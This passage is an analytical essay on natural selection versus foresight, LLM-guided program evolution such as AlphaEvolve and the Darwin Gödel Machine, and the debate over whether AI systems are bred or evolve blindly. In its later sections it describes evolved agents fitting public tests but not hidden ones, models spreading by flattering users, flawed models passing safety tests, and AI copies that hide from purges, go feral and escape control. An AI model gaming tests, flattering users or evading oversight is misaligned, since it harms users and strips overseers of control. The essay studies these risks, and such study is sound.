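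The tester has to remember which choices she has already checked. Natural selection keeps no such record, but one is hardly necessary. A blind process that changes one choice at random each time and keeps only improvements takes about 59 tests on average when ten choices are wrong at the start. The number of tests falls from 524,000 to 59 because partial success is now rewarded, not because the process is intelligent.

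Intelligence doesn't automatically help with the all-or-nothing version either. A genius guessing the combination of a well-made lock needs as many tries as anyone else, unless she knows something about how the lock works. If she could work out ten of the 20 choices from theory, only 1,024 combinations would remain. Intelligence reduces the number of trials by using knowledge about the problem, and without that knowledge it may not reduce them at all.

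### Predictions and models

The predictions used in foresight usually come from a model, such as a mental picture, an equation or a simulation. Testing an idea in a model makes failure less harmful. An engineer whose simulated bridge collapses loses an hour of computing, while an animal that tries a bad place to cross a river may drown.

Foresight also lets an agent prepare for something that doesn't exist yet, whereas selection can't favour a part for what it will do later. In his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that human designers can make a part because another part they haven't designed yet will need it. They can also change several interdependent parts together and learn from a single test.

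Selection relies instead on numbers. A large population tries many variants at once, and a failure that kills an individual may have almost no effect on its lineage. Selection also preserves responses that worked in the past, like the young squirrel's habit of storing nuts. A good model can give the right answer about a situation that no ancestor met, but a bad one can mislead, as Dezfouli and colleagues found with the adversary they trained against the wrong kind of learner.

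### Steps that make things worse

Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape, so they call a stretch of harmful intermediate steps a valley. Suppose two changes to a bacterium are useful together, but either alone slows its reproduction by 10 per cent. An engineer who understood this would make both at once.

Selection can favour a combination of changes only after the combination has arisen by chance. Suppose two changes help a cell only when they occur together, and each alone reduces reproduction by 10 per cent. In a population of a billion cells, if each change arises once in 100 million copies, about ten new cells with each change appear in every generation. Their descendants die out after about ten generations on average, so about 100 cells carry each change at any time. One of these 200 cells will acquire the missing change about once every 500,000 generations. If three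 changes were needed, and each reduced reproduction by 10 per cent until all three were present, the wait would be about three trillion generations.

Lineages often avoid fitness valleys. An intermediate step may be harmless and spread by chance, or a change in the environment may make it useful for a while. It may also be useful for another purpose. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly.

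People also get stuck in valleys, accepting losses that never lead to anything better. A company that knows its new product will lose money for three years shows foresight only if it has some reason to believe the fourth year will be better.

### Lessons from elsewhere

Yudkowsky speaks of "evolutions" in the plural because lineages evolve separately, so foxes can't acquire venom from snakes. When one lineage evolves a useful design, the others have to evolve it independently or do without. Human inventors, by contrast, can copy a rival's design within months.

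Selection can reuse what it has already produced, but only by reusing the part itself. Bacteria can pass genes to one another, including genes for drug resistance, and a lineage can put old parts to new uses, as with feathers. A person who notices that triangles make a bridge rigid can use triangles in a bicycle frame, though the two objects have no parts in common. Selection has no way to store that general principle separately from the things that embody it.

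### Why selection is slow

Yudkowsky estimates that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. His formula is:

Generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the population size, s is the advantage, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.51, and 2 × 11.51 / 0.03 is about 768.

The formula follows from how the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows. The ratio is about 1 to N when the mutation starts in one individual and about N to 1 when it is nearly universal, so it must grow by a factor of N². It grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation, so this takes ln(N²) / ln(1 + s) generations, which is close to 2 ln(N) / s when s is small.

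This derivation assumes that the population stays the same size and mixes freely, and that the advantage stays at 3 per cent however common the mutation becomes. It also assumes that the mutation spreads, but most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear early by chance. Yudkowsky gives the chance of spreading as twice the advantage, or 6 per cent here. In a population of a million, where a particular copying error happens once in 100 million copies, the same mutation arises about once every 100 generations. On average, it would have to arise about 17 times, over some 1,700 generations, before it spread.

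Mutations that depend on one another take even longer to spread. Suppose B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals that also have A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent, so B has a 0.1 per cent chance of spreading. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

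The contrast is real, but it slightly overstates the programmer's advantage. She starts with a programming language that other people took decades to develop. Many mutations can also spread through a sexually reproducing population at the same time, so evolution isn't limited to one improvement every 768 generations.

Generation length also matters. At about 25 years per generation, 768 human generations take 19,200 years. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes take less than 11 days. *evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the speed of biological evolution can't tell us the speed of artificial evolution, because code can travel across the planet in seconds. Copying can be that fast, but selection also depends on test results, and faster copying does not shorten a test that takes a day.

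### Dennett's four kinds of creature

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and again in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett described a sequence of four imaginary creatures, each with a different way of finding out what works. Genes fix the behaviour of a Darwinian creature, so a badly designed one dies or leaves few offspring. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries different actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards. It can improve within its lifetime if its first mistake doesn't kill it.

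A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tries its actions in an inner model before taking them. Popper observed that this lets our hypotheses die in our place. Finally, a Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, thinks with tools it gets from others, such as words, numbers and maps. Yudkowsky's programmer is a Gregorian creature.

Trial and selection continue at every stage, but bad trials do less harm at the later ones. The orchid is Darwinian, and a simple reinforcement learning system is roughly Skinnerian. KataGo searches through possible continuations before it moves, so it is Popperian, but only in Go. An animal might have an accurate inner model of its territory but no model of its rivals. Intelligence therefore doesn't appear at a single point in the sequence, and a creature may be far along in one respect without having advanced in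 another.

The differences can be large even though the sequence is gradual. A reed warbler with an inner model of its nest could predict how the nest would look if a cuckoo had laid an egg in it. A Skinnerian warbler, which learns only from the results of its own actions, would have to raise a few cuckoos before it could learn to avoid doing so, and it might never get a clear signal that anything had gone wrong.

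### Thought as trial and selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that even the best human thinking works much as evolution does. In a 1960 paper, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, he argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on producing variants blindly and keeping the ones that succeed. He recognized that there are shortcuts, such as sight, which lets an animal find a wall without walking into it. But he held that these shortcuts contain knowledge from earlier blind trials, and that at some level they involve blind trials of their own.

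Campbell used "blind" to mean that a trial can't benefit from knowledge that only its own result will provide, not that the trial is random. He is almost certainly right that discovery is blind in this sense, because nobody knows what they will discover before they discover it. But this sense is weak, because it applies to any guess that might be wrong, including a well-informed one. If "blind" instead means that good ideas are no more likely to come up than bad ones, the claim is false of most experts. A chess master seriously considers only a few of the legal moves, and those tend to be good.

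Campbell could reply that the master learned from losing games which moves to consider. That is plausible, but she has the skill now, however she acquired it. In the design with 20 choices, someone who knows ten of the answers has 1,024 combinations left to try, even if she learned those answers by blind guessing. Campbell gives a good reason to think that foresight grew out of trial and selection, but he doesn't show that it adds nothing to that process.

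### Evolution as learning

Evolution may be more like thought than it seems. The computer scientist Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that natural selection can learn from its past in the same sense as a neural network can. A network learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between its units. Selection can similarly strengthen or weaken the connections through which genes regulate one another, and those connections determine which variants are likely to appear next.

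*Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, Watson's popular account of this work, uses limbs as an example. If an animal's forelimbs and hindlimbs change length independently, evolving to be taller takes several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off. If past selection has linked the limbs, a single mutation can lengthen all four, so the population avoids this fitness valley without any foresight.

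The same thing could happen to the design with 20 choices. Suppose past selection had linked the choices into four groups of five, so that each group switches together between two settings, one of which is right. Only 2⁴ = 16 combinations would remain, even if the design still worked only when all four groups were right.

This point is substantial because it gives selection something like the engineer's knowledge of the problem. It also qualifies the claim that selection can't carry a lesson to a new case. But the links help only if the new problem has the same structure as the old ones. If the new problem required a long forelimb and a short hindlimb, the linked animal would be worse off than one without the link, and its lineage would have to lose the link through further trial and selection. A person who knew why the limbs were linked might see at once that the link no longer suited. Watson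 himself says that evolution learns in this way without thinking ahead. His argument supports treating selection as a kind of learning more than it supports treating it as a kind of foresight.

### Brains and neurons

Dennett has often stressed that comprehension is built out of parts that have none. People understand things even though none of their neurons do. Someone might conclude that natural selection could also have foresight, even though no gene or organism within it knows what selection is doing.

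So a process can have foresight even if none of its parts do, but this depends on how the parts are arranged. A heap of neurons has no foresight. A brain does because its neurons are arranged so that some of their activity represents actions the person has not taken and affects which one she takes. Researchers have found nothing in natural selection that represents a future population and affects which variants survive today. If they did, it would be reasonable to say that selection had some foresight.

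### Programs that language models improve

An intelligent system can propose variants while a blind test selects among them, if the two jobs are separate. Programmers have long bred programs by random mutation, with limited success on large ones. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that such methods could handle about 37 lines of code before the number of possibilities became too large. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) proposed replacing random mutation with a language model, which would be given a program and a short description of the kind of change to make.

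Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It gives these and their scores to a language model, which proposes changes to the parent.
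3. It runs the new program and records the score.
4. It adds the new program to the database, from which better programs are more likely to become parents.

AlphaEvolve has changed programs hundreds of lines long. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For the previous 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. A rule it produced for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

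Unlike mutations, these variants aren't blind, because the model draws on the earlier programs and a great deal of other code. Its proposals are still often wrong, so the tests are necessary. For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve wrote a search program, which then had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to look for the answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this is an advantage because the language model costs much more to run than the search programs it writes.

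### Which half does the work

*EvoMO-SR* (2026) compared a language model's mutations with random ones in a system that searches for formulas to fit data. The language model's mutations led to more accurate formulas. The evidence is thin, with five runs on two oscillator datasets, but the result is what one would expect.

However, the model's knowledge can also narrow its search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models change small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation showed no comparable narrowing. Unlike a random mutator, a language model is biased towards certain kinds of program, and it may keep returning to them when the solution is of another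 kind. The experiment doesn't show that random mutation would find better programs, because nothing in it rewarded good ones.

To see what selection contributes, Novikov and colleagues tried a version of AlphaEvolve that always gave the model the same starting program, so it couldn't build on its successes. This version did clearly worse than the full system on both tasks used for the comparison.

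Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, got a different result with ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve. They compared it with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. The first method asked a language model for many independent programs and took the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random sample of its earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

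ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so some of these results may be due to luck. Selection seems to matter more on some problems than on others. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods reached only 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

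Gideoni and colleagues found that people's framing of a problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods they compared had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. None of the systems could restate the problem themselves, because they could not change the scoring program that defined it.

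*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the language models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. Much of the progress also came from adjusting numbers instead of inventing methods. The researchers took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 tests for each. Thirteen of them did at least as well as the best program from the whole run.

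Some of the gains on programming contests were only apparent. On at least 30 per cent of the problems, two of the four systems produced programs that fit the public tests but not the hidden ones that decided the contest. A clever source of variants evidently doesn't prevent selection from exploiting flaws in a score, and may even find those flaws sooner.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the systems described so far, the part that proposes changes stays the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which that part improves as well. The system is named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such a machine would rely entirely on foresight. Since nobody can prove that a change will help a real AI system, Zhang and colleagues replaced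 the proof with a test.

The system breeds coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software, and keeps them in an archive. An agent from the archive reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, but the language model stays the same. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring are more likely to become parents, though every agent in the archive has some chance.

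After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems it tried from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had, for example, given themselves better editing tools and begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

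Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so improvements in coding did not lead to better changes, and progress soon slowed. The other kept no archive and always built on the newest agent that could still edit code, so one bad change held back everything after it.

The archive lets the search cross valleys, where scores fall before they rise. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two that scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A process that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The archive doesn't identify which weak agents are promising, so the search also tests many that lead to no improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), tries to reduce this waste by judging an agent by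 its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. It can therefore favour an agent with a poor score whose early descendants do well. The information for that choice still comes from past trials, although the choice looks a little like foresight.

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing since then. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

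These faults make the figure of 50 per cent hard to interpret, but they don't easily explain the rise from 20, because the first agent used the same language model and faced the same faults. Selection could still have favoured agents that were good at getting the model to recall solutions it had seen. Performance on Polyglot suggests that this isn't the full explanation. The agent bred on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent there, about twice the first agent's score, although Polyglot had played no part in its selection. The agent bred on Polyglot showed a smaller improvement on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent compared with the first agent's 20.

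The benefits also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of 200 tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. So trial and selection produced improvements that also worked in new cases, though a language model chose what to try.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was slow. One run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new agent. Many programmers would have thought of some of its changes in an afternoon, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it. Its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed, and, as Boudry points out, people chose the benchmarks that decided which agents would reproduce. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can edit its own procedure for making changes.

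## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve blindly

People chose the benchmarks used to select which agents reproduced in the Darwin Gödel Machine, much as a farmer chooses which cows to breed. If people keep this role as AI develops, AI systems should mostly have the traits people select. If they lose it, the most common systems will be those best at spreading, regardless of how they affect people. Researchers disagree about how close people are to losing this role and how much keeping it would protect them.

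### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known evolutionary argument for expecting dangerous AI comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It has four steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more widely than others.
2. Natural selection therefore acts on AI, and competition between companies and between countries may make it stronger than developers' efforts at safety.
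3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, which help their bearer spread, often at the expense of others.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, and once they are more capable than people, they could take control away from them.

The first step is easy to accept, because resemblance doesn't require exact copying, and companies produce it whenever they reuse a design or a set of training data.

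For the third step, Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other deeply integrated into a company's daily work. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so systems like the second become more common, even if nobody wanted one that was hard to remove. Likewise, a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", and may earn its owner more money.

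Selection can produce harmful behavior without bad intentions. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals because lions that spared those cubs would leave fewer of their own. These killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. Hendrycks also expects AI systems to spread merely by appearing useful. People who reward a system for saying what they think is true will also reward it for repeating their mistakes. Wen and colleagues later found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

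The argument's weakness is that it uses the word "selfish" too broadly. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts a system as selfish if it helps people build AI that is more intelligent but harder for them to interpret. If "selfish" means only this, the third step is almost certainly true, because any widespread system has traits that helped it spread. But a spreadsheet that replaces clerks does not resist deletion. The fourth step needs systems that keep themselves running or gain power against people's wishes, and selection favours such systems only in some environments.

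### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich find a similar ambiguity in "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, but the expectation of selfishness is based on evolution in the wild. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to the theory of selection. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory, but they think the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

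They use Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces to describe the difference. The table below compares AI development with a typical Darwinian population on each dimension:

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High but imperfect, with at most about one mutation per 10 billion base pairs in animal and plant cells | Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most changes are deliberate |
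| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes large, as when engineers replace a whole design |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes usually have small effects on success | Varies, since one wrong character can break a program |
| Source of success | Mainly the individual's own features | Partly outside advantages, such as a company's market power |
| Reproductive specialisation | Only certain cells produce the next generation | Developers make new models, and most deployed copies leave no descendants |
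| Lines of descent | From parents to offspring | Tangled, because companies borrow from their rivals |
| Direction by intelligent agents | None | Engineers predict some effects of a change and choose what to keep |

Hendrycks's example of web browsers evolving is an unusual case on the fourth dimension. Internet Explorer lasted partly because Microsoft prevented people from removing it, not because it was a better browser.

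Being less typical doesn't necessarily make a population safer. Boudry and Friederich say that selection is less effective where lineages are tangled, but bacteria also exchange genes, which helps them acquire resistance to drugs. If one company found a profitable way to manipulate its users, it would spread faster through borrowing than through inheritance. The last dimension matters most for safety, as Boudry and Friederich say, because an agent that predicts a harmful result can refuse to reproduce whatever would cause it.

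### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich offer domestication as a better model for AI than life in the wild. An animal population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral when the animals regain that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

Breeding can produce the opposite of selfishness. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Dogs may compete fiercely to reproduce, but the winners are the ones people like. AI systems are in a similar position. People decided to build a successor to GPT-4 and chose what it should be like, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself.

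The model does not imply that AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Such systems would still be domesticated, and the danger would come from what their breeders wanted.

Market competition might force companies to breed AI systems that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They also mention nuclear power, which critics once expected to become more dangerous under competition.

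But passengers want to survive their flight, and everyone hears about a crash, so airlines have a reason to prevent crashes. A chatbot that flatters its users may harm them without their noticing, and they may like it better for the flattery. Competition then rewards the company for the harmful flattery. So the aviation example is reassuring about failures that customers can see and dislike, but not about products that exploit their biases.

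### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The 2026 exchange in PNAS began from much the same distinction. Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. Boudry accepts this distinction as equivalent to his own between domesticated and feral. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he says everything depends on what the selection pressures are and who controls reproduction.

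Müller and colleagues cite Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Tom Ray wrote in 1990, as part of their evidence about ecosystems. According to adaptivesoftware's *The artificial life lesson*, Ray got the idea as a graduate student at Harvard in the late 1970s, when a stranger from MIT's AI laboratory mentioned that a computer program could copy itself. Ray immediately thought of adding mutation. He built a simulated computer with about thirty instructions and released a self-copying program into its memory.

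Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. Random errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processing time, and a routine removed old or faulty programs when the memory filled up. Ray set no target for the programs to reach. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They lacked the instructions for copying, so they ran those of a neighbouring program. They took less time to copy because they were shorter. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and hyper-parasites evolved that took processing time from the parasites.

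Tierra is strong evidence that selfish traits can arise without anyone designing them or being selfish. It is not evidence about exploiting biases, because the hosts made no judgements that a parasite could distort. It is also weak evidence about how likely AI systems are to end up in similar conditions. Ray's programs only copied themselves, whereas a commercial AI system gets copied because somebody wants to use it. Tierra was also confined to its simulated computer, as Boudry notes.

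Boudry therefore agrees that blind evolution of AI, as in an ecosystem scenario, would be dangerous, and he supports banning AI systems that replicate themselves. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues about whether current methods are approaching blind evolution, and whether breeding is as risky as they say.

### Breeding for ability

Müller and colleagues do not think domestication is a reassuring precedent for AI. People mostly bred animals and plants for things like milk and large seeds, which didn't affect people's ability to control them. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because they have more of it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this selection will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

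Boudry answers with his example of chess programs, which became stronger without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that ability doesn't always reduce control, but they can only choose moves. When a system can write software, persuade people and run for days without supervision, its abilities directly affect whether anyone can stop it. They can make mistakes harder to contain even if the system has no desire to dominate anyone.

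The disagreement is partly about how selecting for one trait changes another that is correlated with it, which can be calculated with the Price equation. Suppose AI systems vary in ability and in how easily people can control them. Both traits have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.2. If developers copy only the top 10 per cent by ability, average ability rises by about 1.75 and average controllability falls by about 0.35. If they copy the top 10 per cent by the sum of the two, both averages rise by about 1.11. More generally, if they score each system as ability plus *w* times controllability, the score's covariance with controllability is *w* − 0.2, so average controllability falls only if *w* is below 0.2.

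Breeding for ability is therefore dangerous only if increasing ability reduces control and breeders give control too little weight. Dog breeders gave obedience a lot of weight. AI companies say they give control a lot of weight too, but they face rivals who may give it less.

An October 2026 experiment demonstrates the effect with a different pair of traits. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simulated market for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each round, every copy answered the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

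Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, each with a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The model received no information about the payment rules when answering or rewriting. A third set of runs had no payments and removed two agents at random each round.

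| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These are averages over ten runs of each kind. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit, so prompts that told the model not to show its working spread. One began "You are a silent calculator". Without written working, the model usually got the sums wrong. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

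Pilgrim and colleagues used random removal to check whether rewriting alone caused the changes. Accuracy rose with random removal, and although the rise was not statistically significant, it suggests that rewriting tended to produce more careful prompts. Selection for low token use overcame this tendency.

This was a breeder scenario, because the researchers set the payment rules and controlled reproduction. Nobody chose inaccurate agents, but the payment rule favoured them because accuracy and token use were correlated. The result doesn't show that real markets will do the same. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, and they picked two traits they already knew to be linked. Most customers would also stop paying for wrong sums, but they often can't check an answer, and then they are more like the market that paid for any answer.

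### Who controlled whom

People other than the developer can also select an AI system's traits. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues as warning that users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify AI systems, especially ones whose parameters are public. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and a criminal for skill at attack. Müller and colleagues think this is more like an ecosystem than animal breeding.

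Boudry replies that having many breeders isn't the same as having none. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crops without any central plan, and people have bred dogs in many directions. He thinks a variety of aims makes AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type. If some users breed a harmful system, the harm comes from their intentions, as with a tobacco company that designs cigarettes to be addictive.

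However, having different aims does not protect people from a weakness they share. Suppose 100 groups of users each push AI in a different direction, but all are slightly more likely to keep a system that agrees with them. Their different aims may cancel out across the population of systems, while the preference for agreement adds up.

Many of these choices also involve little foresight. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Darwin's distinction between two kinds of artificial selection. In methodical selection, the breeder has a particular result in mind. In unconscious selection, people keep the individuals they prize most and destroy the worthless ones without thinking about improving the breed, yet they cause great changes over generations. Boudry himself says that the decisions behind medieval crops were often unconscious. A person who keeps the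 cow that gives the most milk is not predicting what cows will be like in a century. She is more like a wasp choosing between orchids than an engineer, although, unlike the wasp, she gets what she wants.

This distinction helps with Müller and colleagues' question of who controlled whom when people bred sweeter sugar beet and stronger cannabis, which Boudry answered by comparing the plants to poodles. The five conditions for exploiting a bias give different answers for the three cases:

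| Condition | Poodle | Sugar beet | Cannabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | None, if the owner wants a fluffy dog | Some people eat more sugar than they would choose on reflection | Some people use more than they would choose on reflection |
| Use | Fluffiness works through a liking, not a mistake | Doubtful, since the sugar is the same whichever beet it comes from | A stronger plant acts directly on the user |
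| Gain | The lineage spreads | The lineage spreads | The lineage spreads |
| Loss | None by the owner's aims | Worse health for some | Worse health or lost time for some |
| History | People bred it for its looks | Factories want more sugar per tonne however much people eat | Holds if stronger plants spread because of their hold on users |

Boudry is right about the poodle, because an owner who wanted a fluffy dog and got one hasn't made a mistake. But if buyers mistook a puppy's flat face for a sign of good health, when it made breathing difficult, the breed could spread through their misjudgement. A breeder's involvement would not rule out exploitation.

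Sugar beet is a weaker example than it seems. Overeating may increase the area planted with beet, but it doesn't favour sweeter beets over less sweet ones, because the person eating a biscuit can't tell which beet the sugar came from. Selection for sucrose would have happened even if nobody overate.

Cannabis is a better example for Müller and colleagues, since users experience the difference between plants. If people who wanted to use less kept returning to the strongest variety, and growers planted more of it as a result, the plant would meet all five conditions. But growers might also prefer strong cannabis because it is easier to smuggle, or users might want it and suffer no harm. We can't tell which explanation is right just from the increase in potency.

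Plants that appeal to human desires do not necessarily harm people, either. Farnam Street's *Coevolution and Artificial Selection* summarises Michael Pollan's book *The Botany of Desire*, which describes apples, tulips, cannabis and potatoes in terms of the human desires they satisfy. Pollan compares this to the relationship between bees and flowers, which exchange food for transport without needing to be conscious of it. If both sides gain, the loss condition is not met.

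Boudry could accept all this and still say that talk of manipulative plants is redundant. A grower who knows that customers struggle to stop using a plant, and breeds it to have that effect, is exploiting them intentionally. The grower's intention explains the plant's potency and also predicts that the grower will switch crops if another pays better. Boudry and Friederich say that talk of selfish replicators is useful mainly when no intentional agent is doing the selecting.

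That reply works for methodical selection. In unconscious selection, breeders may act intentionally without intending the trait they produce. A grower who replants whatever sells need not know why it sells. Similarly, if OpenAI's account is correct, nobody at the company wanted GPT-4o to flatter people. Users pressed a button when they liked an answer, and none of them was trying to make the model a flatterer. Because no one intended the flattery, it isn't redundant to say that it spread by exploiting people's biases. So a breeder scenario can involve blind exploitation wherever breeders respond to a feature without understanding why they like it.

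### Imperfect control

Müller and colleagues also argue that trying to control evolving AI could make it harder to control. Any measure that catches some systems and misses others favours whatever helped the others escape, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Suppose AI systems are copying themselves across the internet, and one in a million is good at hiding. Security teams run purges that remove 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and afterwards both kinds grow back at the same rate. Each purge multiplies the ratio of hidden to ordinary copies by 50, so the hidden ones are the majority after four purges. Weaker purges that remove 50 per cent of ordinary copies and 25 per cent of hidden ones select less strongly for hiding, because each multiplies the ratio by only 1.5, and the hidden copies become the majority only after 35 purges.

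Control doesn't have to be perfect to avoid this, although the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says it must be. Smallpox, which Boudry mentions as the only human infectious disease people have eradicated, disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone. Each case led to fewer than one new case on average, so the disease died out before a variant could escape. A purge that leaves survivors can still work if they can't replace their losses and no variant that can do so arises in time.

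Boudry accepts that purges would favour evasive systems, and he expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. But he predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A footnote mentions human hunters as an exception, since they wiped out several species of large animals. He thinks feral AI would differ because it would have to compete with well-behaved AI. This depends on defenders having reliable AI systems that are at least as capable as the feral ones.

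A feral system would also start with the traits people had bred into it. A reader commented under Boudry's essay that feral dogs still wag their tails and are less hostile to people than wolves. These inherited traits might delay the evolution of harmful ones, although selection could remove helpfulness if it no longer led to more copies.

The argument about escape applies to breeding too, but an AI system can benefit without leaving the laboratory. If developers discard every model that fails a safety test, some of the remaining models will have passed because they are safe, and others because the test missed what is wrong with them. Developers then copy the flawed models along with the safe ones. If the test missed a model's flaw because of a systematic error in how people judge, that model spreads by exploiting the error.

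### When evaluators see only behaviour

In their reply of July 2026, Müller and colleagues say that tests of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people can judge what a system does but not what produces its behaviour. Rare catastrophic failures may then escape notice. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing a failure. If people use the system for a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

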